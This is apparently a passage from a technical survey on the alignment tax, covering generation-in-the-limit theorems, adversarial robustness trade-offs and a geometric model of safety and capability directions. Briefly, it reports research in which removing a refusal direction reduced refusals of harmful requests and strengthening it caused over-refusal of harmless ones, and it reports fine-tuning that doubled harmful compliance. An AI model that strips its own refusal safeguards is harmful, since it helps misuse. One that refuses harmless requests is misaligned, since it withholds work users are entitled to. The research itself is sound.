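The list of languages L_n shows how a generator can have broad coverage and still stop making mistakes. Whenever the adversary reveals a new number that is not a power of two, the generator can guess the smallest number that neither player has produced. At every other step it outputs the smallest unused power of two. If K is some L_n, fewer than n numbers can trigger a guess, so the mistakes stop. If K is all the whole numbers, every guess is valid, and the generator makes one for each number the adversary reveals that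 is not a power of two. Powers of two make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers, so the generator covers at least half of K. The general algorithm is much more complicated but has a similar property. It works from a provisional set of strings, and at infinitely many steps that set contains everything the adversary will ever reveal, so the generator is never permanently limited to a small part of K.

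Suppose the safety requirement is that mistakes eventually stop, capability is measured by density, and the baseline is a generator that knows K. The valid generator that has to learn from examples reaches the same density as the baseline, one half, so the minimum tax is zero.

### Gaps that every valid generator must leave

A set can have high density and still have large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei give the example of the whole numbers with every stretch from 2^k to 2^k + k deleted. The remaining numbers have density 1, because the deleted stretches are short compared with everything before them, but the gaps grow without limit. If similar strings lie close together in the ordering, a long gap could be a whole topic or style that the generator never produces.

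Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore used lower Banach density, which measures the lowest share of K that the generator covers in any sufficiently long stretch, wherever the stretch lies. The guarantee of one half fails on this measure because, for some countable lists, every generator whose mistakes eventually stop must leave arbitrarily long stretches of K almost entirely uncovered.

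*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) describes the mechanism. A chain of candidates that starts with K, each contained in the one before, divides K into layers. Each layer holds the strings that are in one candidate but not in the next. The generator can safely use a layer only after the adversary reveals a string from it, which rules out the smaller candidate, so the adversary gets the first pick in every layer. If ten neighbouring strings all lie in one layer, each player can take five, but if they lie in ten different layers, the adversary takes all ten. A finite chain has too few layers to have much effect on a very long stretch of strings, but some infinite lists contain suitable chains for stretches of every length. The languages L_n are too simple for this, and the best generator still covers half of every long stretch there.

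The same paper gives an exact formula for the best local density, b(K), and shows that it can take any value from 0 to one half. A generator told the target in advance would reach one half, so the coverage lost by staying valid on the other candidates is at least one half minus b(K). This lower bound on the tax holds for all algorithms, and in the worst case all the local coverage is lost. However, the lists that force low values were constructed for the proofs, and it is unclear whether the possible rules of a human language nest in the same way.

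Language models represent text as points in a space with many dimensions, where a region of similar texts is closer to a box than to a segment of a line. In two or more dimensions, even a generator that knows K can have a local density of zero, because any generator leaves some long, thin boxes poorly covered. Part of the lost coverage is therefore unrelated to validity. There may also be no single best generator, since covering one target as well as possible can force worse coverage of another. In that case, the minimum tax depends on which targets the developer cares about most.

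### Whether more errors allow more breadth

All of these results require the generator's errors to eventually stop. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) lets errors continue forever at a limited rate. A generator meets an error rate β if, in the long run, at most a fraction β of steps produce an invalid output. Allowing continued errors does not improve ordinary density on countable collections, because a generator whose errors eventually stop can already cover half of K. The paper therefore studies uncountable collections.

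One such collection contains every set of whole numbers that includes all the powers of two. A generator can avoid mistakes by outputting only powers of two, but its coverage is zero, and allowing it to make errors does not help. At odd steps, the adversary reveals the smallest number that is not a power of two and that neither player has produced. At even steps, it reveals the next power of two. K is the set of all the numbers the adversary reveals. If the generator guesses a number that is not a power of two, the adversary never reveals it, so the guess is wrong. The generator's valid outputs are therefore all powers of two, which make up a share of zero of K because K also contains at least a quarter of the other numbers in the long run. This holds however often the generator errs. Gambling worked on the list of L_n because that list was countable and did not contain a language for every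 possible set of rejected guesses.

For other collections, a generator cannot avoid errors. For every β above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which the lowest error rate any algorithm can achieve is β. If K can be any infinite set of whole numbers, the adversary can make every output wrong.

A further theorem covers both error and breadth. For any β above zero and any density α up to one half, there is a collection where one algorithm achieves error rate β and density α, no algorithm has a lower error rate, and no algorithm has a higher density however often it errs. Within any one of these collections, the generator cannot gain breadth by giving up accuracy, because no algorithm can meet an error limit below β and raising the limit above β does not allow a higher density. If safety is measured by the error rate, the tax T(s) is zero up to the safety level corresponding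 to β and infinite beyond it.

### Valid strings that are also harmful

This model treats invalid strings as wrong but not harmful. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) added a second list of candidate languages, for harmful strings. The adversary picks a true language K and a harmful language H, and reveals all the strings of both, labelling each by the language it comes from. A string can belong to both, so one that first appears as valid may later turn out to be harmful. The generator must eventually output only unseen strings that are in K but not in H. If there are only finitely many such strings, or none, it must eventually output only a special symbol, ⊥, which amounts to a refusal.

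They proved that eventually naming the safe set is impossible in general, and that safe generation is at least as hard as naming K in Gold's original problem. The second proof uses a safe generator to compare candidate languages. If the generator is given one candidate as the true language and another as the harmful one, a refusal indicates that the first is contained in the second. With enough comparisons, an algorithm could sort the candidates by inclusion and pick the smallest that fits the examples, which would eventually be K. The proof assumes that after some point the safe generator is right about every pair at once. The definition guarantees such a point only for each pair separately, so this step needs more argument when the list of candidates is infinite.

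The impossibility doesn't depend on that step, because Anastasopoulos and colleagues also prove it directly. The languages L_n give a small example. Suppose every whole number is valid, and the harmful set is either some L_n or everything. The adversary starts as if only the numbers in L_1 were harmful. Infinitely many safe numbers remain, so the generator must eventually output one. The adversary then reveals 3 as harmful, continues as if the harmful set were L_3, and waits for the next output. If the generator eventually refuses every time, the adversary keeps the current L_n, and the refusals are wrong. Otherwise, the adversary continues until everything is harmful, and the generator has answered infinitely often when it should have stopped.

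Letting the generator output anything when no safe string exists would make that example easy, but others would remain impossible. Suppose the truth is that all whole numbers are valid and the even ones are harmful. For each n, consider an alternative in which the only valid numbers are the odd numbers up to n and all even numbers, and the only harmful numbers are the even numbers up to n and all multiples of four. The adversary reveals the odd numbers up to n and waits. Under the alternative, every correct new output is even, so the generator must eventually output an even number. The adversary then repeats this with a larger n. As this continues, the generator outputs harmful numbers infinitely often, even though every odd number is safe.

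Safe generation is possible if every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The generator then chooses a small candidate for K and a large one for H. These choices may exclude some safe strings but never admit harmful ones, and the condition guarantees that some safe strings remain. Safe generation is also possible if K and H share only finitely many strings, or if the generator can eventually identify both languages and can ask an oracle whether one lies inside the other. Neither of these two abilities is enough alone. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that in practice an overly broad definition of harm can make the task intractable, while a narrow one, such as all strings containing the word "bomb", is easy to satisfy.

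These theorems establish which cases are possible but do not bound the coverage lost in them. The cautious strategy omits some safe strings, but the guarantee of one half does not automatically apply here, because its proof does not involve a harmful language.

### Deadlines, data and the value of coverage

The impossibility results hold for any architecture and any amount of computation, which is rare in work on the alignment tax. But they assume that the generator learns only from examples an adversary chooses to reveal. Gold showed that a learner can name K if it sees every string labelled as inside or outside K. Developers work somewhere between these two settings. They collect examples of bad answers as well as good ones, and although some people try to poison the training data, nobody arranges it to mislead the model at every step.

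The positive results do not limit how late a mistake can occur. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) considers two languages that share exactly n strings. The adversary reveals the shared strings first, and at step n + 1 it can force a mistake by choosing whichever language the generator did not. The generator makes only one mistake, but it may come after a million correct outputs. For a finite list of candidate languages, the paper gives an algorithm that makes at most as many mistakes as the base-two logarithm of the number of candidates, so at most nine for a thousand candidates. Nine is a small number of factual errors, but it is possibly too many if each mistake is as dangerous as a recipe for nerve gas.

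Learning can also take far too long. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Generation*, as Anastasopoulos and colleagues report, that the number of examples needed may exceed any computable bound, even for simple classes of languages. Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) have begun to study learners with limited memory in *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*. These learners must eventually describe a valid part of K that omits at most a fixed number of strings. A bound for such learners would be closer to T(s) with a budget R than any bound that allows unlimited resources.

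Coverage also matters more for some uses than for others. A company generating synthetic training data or a novelist looking for ideas is worse off when a generator stops producing whole kinds of valid text. A student who asks for a proof needs only one valid proof, which a generator can supply even if it covers almost none of them.

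## Adversarial robustness, where a trade-off was proved and then tested on real data

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after someone changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A robust classifier gives the same label despite such changes. Researchers have proved that robustness must reduce accuracy on certain artificial data, then checked whether real images resemble that data.

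Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a limit ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes at ε. Here the safety gain s is the rise in robust accuracy, and the tax is the fall in standard accuracy.

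The usual defence is adversarial training, which searches for a damaging change to each training image and then trains the model on the changed image. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training gave 92.2% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Adversarial training gave 79.6% and 41.9%. The minimum tax for 41.9% robust accuracy is therefore at most 12.6 points, and they asked whether some of that loss was unavoidable.

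### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Their theorem concerns invented data with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. The first feature of each example equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d other features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. One of these weak features alone barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it very well, because averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

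An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can move the mean of the weak features from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the opposite class, and the averaging classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

For any attack limit of at least 2η, Tsipras and colleagues proved that

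standard accuracy ≥ 1 − δ implies robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p).

If p is 0.95 and δ is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 0.19, so any classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% standard accuracy, the limit rises to 76%.

Counting examples shows where the 19% comes from. Among 1,000 unaltered examples, the first feature is wrong in about 50. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only 10 mistakes, so it can follow the first feature over the weak ones in at most a fifth of those 50 cases. If the attacker alters all 1,000 examples, the first feature is right and the weak features are misleading in 950 of them. This is the same conflict as before, so the classifier again follows the first feature at most a fifth of the time and gets at most 190 right.

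The full proof also covers a classifier that goes against all the evidence. Let u be the probability that it follows the first feature when the weak features disagree, and v the probability that it contradicts both when they agree. Then

standard error = (1 − p)u + pv,

accuracy under this attack = pu + (1 − p)v.

Because p is at least one half, the second quantity is at most p/(1 − p) times the first.

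With p = 0.95, every 19 points of robust accuracy therefore require giving up at least one point of standard accuracy, measured from a perfect score. This bound is close to exact. A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% on both measures, and choosing at random between it and the averaging classifier gives almost all the other points on the line. More training data cannot help, since the proof applies even to a classifier whose designer knows the distribution exactly.

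A weaker attacker would make the trade-off disappear, though. If η were 0.1 and the attacker could change each feature by only 0.05, the average would stay five standard deviations on the correct side, and the averaging classifier would be almost perfect with or without the attack.

### Measuring the distance between real classes

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the accuracy lost on real images might have the same cause. To support this, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely predicted the digit, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. This result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that every accurate classifier must rely on fragile features.

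Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested the premise by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. An attacker can make two images identical only if they are at most 2ε apart, because each can move by at most ε towards the other. The measurements covered datasets including MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (animal photographs in a few broad classes).

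| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Twice the usual attack limit (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

All the distances exceed 2ε once three images from SVHN and a handful from Restricted ImageNet are removed. The removed images were either duplicates with conflicting labels or extremely noisy.

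If images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can label each input by the class it lies closest to. An attack of size r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so the label doesn't change (ties occur only at the exact limit). Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to these image tasks. Tsipras's data don't meet this condition because normal distributions extend without limit, so examples from the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together.

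This argument proves less than its conclusion suggests. The distances come from finite collections of images, while the proof defines its classifier using the location of every class, including images nobody has photographed yet. A new picture of a cat could be far from every known picture of a dog and even farther from every known picture of a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the classes might be close together if the data were unlimited, but argued that such images must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

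The proof still holds for the invented data, but it bounds the tax on a real task only if measurements of the real data show the kind of overlap it assumes. Results vary between datasets. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) checked 13 datasets for a separation of only 0.00001. Eight passed, while the other five contained very similar examples with different labels. In the worst case, separating the classes would leave only 68% of the examples. *OCCAM* (2024) found gaps between the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, but a gap rules out a trade-off only if it is larger than the attack.

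### The smallest possible robust error

When some images do lie close enough to confuse, one can calculate how many errors the attacker can force. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) does this for two equally common classes. If the attacker can turn an image from each class into the same picture, any classifier must get at least one of the two wrong. The bound comes from pairing up as many such images as possible, using each image only once. With n images per class and M pairs, every classifier makes at least M errors on the 2n images. For example, with 2,000 images per class and 200 pairs, the robust error is at least 5%. A theorem about matchings guarantees that some classifier achieves this minimum.

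For general distributions the pairing becomes an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Matching two images costs nothing if the attacker can make them identical and one unit otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost, then

minimum robust error = (1 − C)/2.

When the attacker can change nothing, C is the total variation distance, and the formula gives half the floor on the two refusal errors. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also uses optimal transport to derive bounds that hold for every classifier.

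A positive minimum here limits safety but doesn't by itself imply a tax. Bhagoji and colleagues showed this using data from two normal distributions. If the noise is equal and independent in every feature and the attacker's changes are limited in ℓ2 norm, the same classifier is best at every attack strength. Attacks still cause errors, but preparing for them doesn't reduce standard accuracy.

When the attacker has an ℓ∞ limit, the most robust classifier can differ from the most accurate one. Suppose one feature has mean 2y, a hundred others have mean 0.2y, and all have variance 1. The most accurate classifier uses all of them and scores 99.8% without an attack, but 89.8% when an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2. That attacker can erase the difference between the classes in the hundred weaker features, so the most robust classifier uses only the strong one. It scores 97.7% without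 an attack and 96.4% under one. Accuracy without an attack therefore falls by 2.1 points, and no training method could avoid this loss while keeping the same robustness, because it comes from the data.

If the minimum robust error is zero, some classifier labels every image correctly both before and after the attack, so the minimum tax on those images is zero. For the pair of CIFAR-10 classes that Bhagoji and colleagues tested, the minimum error under ℓ∞ attacks stayed at zero until the limit on the change to each pixel passed about 0.2. Defences at the time had handled limits only up to 0.1. Under ℓ2 attacks, the minimum rose above zero at larger limits, but trained models made more errors than the minimum.

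*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to the loss that neural networks usually minimise in training, and again found a gap at larger attack limits. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended it to more than two classes. Dai, Ding and colleagues trained a network to distinguish planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At an ℓ2 limit where the minimum error was near zero, the network's error was about 60%, compared with 67% for always guessing "plane".

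Like the separation test, these minimums apply only to the sampled images, so a bound of zero on the sample doesn't guarantee a bound of zero on the distribution it came from. Pydi and Jog therefore also calculated bounds for augmented versions of several datasets, and some were above zero.

### Why trained models still lose accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared several training methods and found that the most robust networks had a large gap between training and test scores. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of its training images correctly, and 93.5% when the images were attacked. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%.

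They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. On SVHN, dropout raised one robust method's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An undefended network had a standard accuracy of 96.7%. Since a routine change raised both scores, the original method was not on the trade-off frontier. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped less, and it slightly lowered robust accuracy for some methods.

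Poor generalisation can't explain all the failures, because Dai and colleagues made their comparison on the training images and their network failed to fit even those. They suggested that the architecture might be unable to represent a robust solution or that the optimisation might fail to find one. Larger architectures brought only small gains.

The loss could also persist with a much better training method if data or computation is limited. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues constructed a problem in which learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can find it. Here T(s) is zero over all classifiers but positive over those a developer could obtain within the budget R. But these tasks are also artificial, and distances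 between images don't show whether CIFAR-10 resembles them.

With very little training data, the tax can be negative. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy when they used few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it once they used more.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with undefended ones. At the 8/255 limit, the most robust CIFAR-10 model had a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 79.6% and 41.9% for Tsipras's adversarially trained network. Much of that network's loss was therefore avoidable, although the newer model is a different and much larger network, so the comparison does not hold resources fixed.

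The best undefended model scored 99.5%, 5.9 points more than the most robust model. That model's robust error is 24.7%, while the distances that Yang and colleagues measured imply that the minimum robust error on these images is zero. On average, the robust models show larger losses.

| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Mean points of standard accuracy lost against the best undefended model | Mean points lost against the same or a similar architecture |
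|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is closer to a comparison with fixed resources, and it shows that a large part of the gap to the best undefended model comes from differences in architecture. Two robust models beat their matched baselines by about 0.4 points each, but neither is a clear case of a negative tax. The CIFAR-10 baseline was a related architecture, because no score was available for the exact one, and Bunzel's ImageNet baselines were trained with the original published recipes, although improved ones exist.

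## The angle between safety and capability directions

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a trade-off from the angle between safety and capability directions inside the model, whereas the bounds for image classifiers depend on distances between images.

At each layer, a language model turns its text into a list of d numbers, called a representation, which we can treat as a point in d-dimensional space. The number d, the model's width, is often a few thousand. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in this space, and the point's position along that direction gives the concept's strength. Refusal is the best-known example from safety research. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction often controls it in chat models. Removing that direction from the representation reduced refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening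 it made models refuse harmless ones.

Young assumes one safety direction, v, and one direction, c, for each capability, all of length 1. The direction c is the one in which the capability score rises fastest. Safety training shifts the representation by some vector δ, and the gains are the projections of δ onto the two directions:

ΔS = ⟨v, δ⟩ and ΔC = ⟨c, δ⟩.

The method class is every shift of length at most B, including shifts that no known training method can produce. This limit stands in for the KL penalty, because the KL divergence of a small shift grows roughly with the square of its length.

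### The frontier for one capability

Let α be the angle between v and c. We can split v into a part along c, of length cos α, and a part perpendicular to c, of length sin α. A shift that changes capability by ΔC has that much of its length along c, so by Pythagoras's theorem at most √(B² − ΔC²) is left for the perpendicular part. Safety gains most when all of the remainder points the same way as the perpendicular part of v, which gives

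ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Some shift reaches every point on this curve, so the bound is exact within the model.

The minimum loss follows from the same picture. A shift of length B gains at least s of safety if it lies within arccos(s/B) of v. To protect capability, we turn the shift from v towards c as far as this requirement allows. It then makes an angle of α − arccos(s/B) with c, so the smallest possible loss is

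T(s) = −B cos(α − arccos(s/B)).

(If the shift can reach c, capability rises by the full B.) A negative value means capability can rise. For angles up to 90°, no achievable safety gain requires losing capability. For larger angles, a loss is unavoidable only when s exceeds B sin α. The following table gives the best possible change in capability when B is 1.

| Angle α | cos²α | s = 0.5 | s = 0.87 | s = 0.95 | s = 1 |
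|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +1 | +0.87 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | +0.87 | +0.5 | +0.31 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.95 | −1 |

At 120°, the model can gain 0.87 units of safety without losing capability, but gaining the last 0.13 lowers capability by half a unit. These losses are relative to the starting model. With the same budget and no safety requirement, a developer could move straight along c and gain a full unit of capability, so the tax is always one unit higher when measured against the best obtainable model. At 60° and s = 1, for example, it is 0.5 instead of −0.5.

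The forced loss at 120° also depends heavily on B. A safety gain of 1 forces a capability loss of 0.5 when B is 1, but no loss when B is 1.16, because the shift can then be large enough to achieve that gain while staying perpendicular to c. A large enough B removes the forced loss at every angle except 180°, so at those other angles the bound constrains developers only when they make small changes to the AI model.

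### What squaring hides

Young summarises the trade-off with a tax rate, τ. For one capability it is cos²α, the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability direction. If training must leave the capability exactly unchanged, the largest possible safety gain is

B√(1 − τ).

Young calls this tax-free safety. It is 87% of the largest gain the budget allows when τ is 0.25, and 99.5% when τ is 0.01.

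But τ is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, even though the full safety gain raises capability by half a unit at 60° and lowers it by half a unit at 120°. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, which is the only thing that distinguishes a capability gain from a loss. Requiring capability to stay constant also hides this difference, and it makes the developer with the 60° model give up 13% of the possible safety gain to prevent a capability improvement.

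The confusion also affects Young's wording. At α = 0, the frontier is ΔS = ΔC, so each unit of safety brings a unit of capability. Yet Young calls the trade-off there "linear and unavoidable" and describes safety gains in this "entangled regime" that come with a nearly equal loss of capability. That description fits 180°. In the second version of the paper, dated 3 March 2026, Young still squares the cosine and calls the trade-off at α = 0 unavoidable, but keeps the sign in a corollary on negative taxes, where a capability improvement that points partly towards v adds to the safety gain.

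The square also affects the theory's predictions for individual tasks. Young expects each capability to fall in proportion to its own squared cosine, but in the model a shift of length B along v changes a capability by B cos α. Cosines of −0.1 and −0.3 therefore give losses in a ratio of one to three, rather than the one to nine that squared cosines would give, and a cosine of +0.3 gives a gain. Rescaling each capability direction to length 1 also discards how strongly each score responds to a shift. If the arithmetic score is ten times as sensitive as the translation score, arithmetic loses ten times as many points at the same angle.

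Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared the representations of reasoning and truthfulness in 40 models, inside attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The median cosine was +0.52. Its square, about 0.27, would count as a fairly high tax rate, even though a positive cosine means that moving along one direction also moves the representation along the other.

### Several capabilities at once

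With more than one capability, Young considers the whole subspace that their directions span. The tax rate τ becomes the squared length of v's projection onto that subspace. If a developer chooses the part of the shift that lies in the subspace, and calls it p, then the largest safety gain is

⟨v, p⟩ + √(B² − |p|²) · √(1 − τ).

The first term is the safety that comes with the chosen changes in capability. The second is the safety available from the rest of the budget in directions that don't affect any capability.

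When the capability directions are perpendicular to one another, τ is the sum of their separate rates, so cosines of 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Young points out that the joint rate can be smaller than the sum when capabilities overlap. It can also be much larger. Suppose v points east, one capability points north, and another points six degrees east of north. Their separate rates are 0 and about 0.01, but the two capability directions together span the plane, so τ is 1 and the formula for tax-free safety gives zero.

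A shift due east nevertheless gives the full safety gain, leaves the first capability unchanged and slightly improves the second. If the second capability pointed six degrees west of north instead, turning the shift six degrees towards north would prevent any loss and still give more than 99% of the safety gain. So, contrary to Young's definition, a τ of 1 doesn't mean that every safety gain requires a capability loss.

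By Farkas's lemma, a result in linear algebra, every safety gain lowers some capability exactly when the direction opposite to v is a combination of the capability directions with no negative weights. With one capability, this happens only when its direction is at 180° to v. With thousands of capabilities, the condition may be easier to satisfy because there are more directions to combine, but τ can't be used to tell whether it holds.

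### Which part of the overlap shrinks with width

Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Some overlaps would exist only for lack of room. Others would remain at any width because the features go together in the training data. Young splits the tax rate accordingly:

τ = τ₀ + R(d).

The irreducible part, τ₀, is the sum of the squared overlaps that remain as the width d grows without limit. The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so if the unrelated features point in random directions, the packing part, R(d), is about m′/d, where m′ is the number of capabilities with no lasting overlap with safety. With 100 such capabilities and a width of 4,096, the packing part is about 0.024, and doubling the width halves it.

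Random overlaps are positive as often as negative, however, so when training moves the representation along v, about half of these capabilities improve slightly and the rest decline slightly. The typical change for each is 1/√d of the shift, or 1.6% at a width of 4,096, so both gains and losses shrink as width increases.

The proof requires the capability directions to be almost perpendicular to one another. Specifically, the number of capabilities times the largest chance overlap must be below one. At a width of 4,096 with 17 million features, that overlap is roughly 0.06 even on favourable assumptions, so the condition allows only about 15 capabilities. Mathematics and programming probably share a good deal, so they may not satisfy it at all. Young argues that the packing part still vanishes without this condition as long as the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the width. If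 the number grows in proportion to the width, the packing part does not shrink.

To tell the two parts apart, Young proposes training models of different widths and measuring each task's rate. As width increases, the rate should fall towards zero for arithmetic and translation but level off above zero for persuasive writing and advanced chemistry. Persuasion and manipulation both involve modelling what readers believe, choosing an emotional framing and anticipating objections, and the chemistry needed to make a dangerous compound is largely ordinary chemistry.

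These examples are plausible, but they don't establish that a loss of capability is unavoidable. A refusal depends on more than chemical knowledge. If the model can tell a student from a poisoner, it can use its knowledge to help the student and withhold it from the poisoner. If it can't, the loss comes from hidden intent, which the bound on refusal errors already covers. Young acknowledges that distinguishing homework from synthesis may take more than one safety direction.

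Developers can influence even the "irreducible" tax, because the overlap τ₀ comes from the data, which they choose. Amin found that reasoning and truthfulness pointed the same way in only 3% of the attention heads of Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), but in every head of Qwen3 (1.7 billion). Amin credits more careful data selection but cannot separate its effect from that of other changes between the two generations.

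Evidence on width itself is weak. Among eight models in the Pythia family, those with higher reasoning scores had lower truthfulness scores, with a correlation of −0.989. When Amin divided both scores by each model's width, the correlation became +0.963. But Amin admits that dividing two scores by the same growing number can by itself produce a positive correlation. These were also base models without safety training.

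### Conflicts between two safety goals

Safety training usually has more than one goal. Young takes two safety directions with cosine ρ between them, and a capability whose cosines with them are a and b. If training holds the capability fixed, the effective angle θ between the goals satisfies

cos θ = (ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The same frontier then applies with θ in place of α. If a and b have opposite signs, θ is smaller than the original angle. Young concludes that preserving such a capability improves the trade-off between the two goals, and predicts that experiments will show this.

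The angle does shrink, but holding a capability fixed can't make a better pair of safety gains available, because it only narrows the choice of shifts. The gains appear to improve because Young divides each one by the length of its direction after removing the capability part, and that length has also shrunk.

Suppose the two goals are perpendicular, a is 0.6, b is −0.2 and B is 1. Holding the capability fixed reduces the angle from 90° to 81°, but the largest equal gain on both goals also falls, from 0.71 to 0.66. If an experiment found better safety outcomes under the constraint, a more likely explanation is that ordinary training had missed the frontier and the constraint happened to move it closer.

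Several safety-related traits may not conflict much. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) extracted directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The directions tended to have positive cosines with one another, though the pattern was weakest in Qwen.

### Evidence for the predictions

Young relates the theory to five earlier lines of work. Null-space training, introduced in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, corresponds to shifts perpendicular to the capability directions. Averaging the weights of models from before and after RLHF corresponds to a straight line inside the curved frontier. Young does not count these matches as evidence for the theory, because any theory with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit them.

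Young calculates that a low-rank update, which confines training to a few directions as in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), would disturb a random capability by 8/4,096, or 0.2%, and compares this with benchmark losses under 1%. The comparison is loose because the 0.2% is the share of the capability direction's squared length that lies in the updated directions, not a drop in benchmark scores.

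A proper test of Young's ordering would measure the angles first, then align the model and compare the predicted losses with the observed ones. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measures only the losses. After training models with a form of direct preference optimization, it found that scores stayed within five points on an extraction task, fell a little on a JSON task, and fell a great deal on a routing task. The losses clearly differ across capabilities, but without the angles they cannot show whether Young's ordering is right.

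Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, came closer, although they trained for capability and measured the effect on safety. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the larger one.

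The safety direction, estimated before training, came from the difference between refusals and compliant answers to 520 harmful prompts. The reasoning direction came from the difference between correct solutions and the model's wrong ones. The cosine between the two directions was negative in the middle and later layers of both models, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. Safety also tended to fall more on prompts whose representations shifted further away from safety, with rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.28.

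In Young's model, a cosine of −0.13 means an angle of about 97°. Safety training would not have to reduce reasoning until the safety gain reached 99% of the maximum the budget allows, and even at that maximum the loss would be only 0.13B. The cosine is negative, as a tax requires, but the conflict is small. The doubling of harmful answers shows how much damage unconstrained training can do at such an angle, though much of it was avoidable.

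Zhu and colleagues then added a penalty for movement along the safety direction. Harmful compliance returned to 10.0% in the smaller model and 11.3% in the larger one. Compared with the original models, scores on graduate-level science questions fell by 3.8 and 2.0 points, but the test has 448 questions, so these drops could be chance. Scores on competition mathematics did not fall consistently.

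The average shift along the safety direction did not predict the loss of safety in the 3B model. The shift was close to zero because layers moved in opposite directions, yet harmful compliance doubled. Penalising movement in seven layers failed because the shift persisted in later layers, and only a penalty on 14 layers restored safety. Young's theory treats one layer at a time, so it doesn't describe this kind of compensation between layers. The same training did not reduce safety while preserving reasoning in a 14B Qwen model, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, or a Mistral model with about 3 billion.

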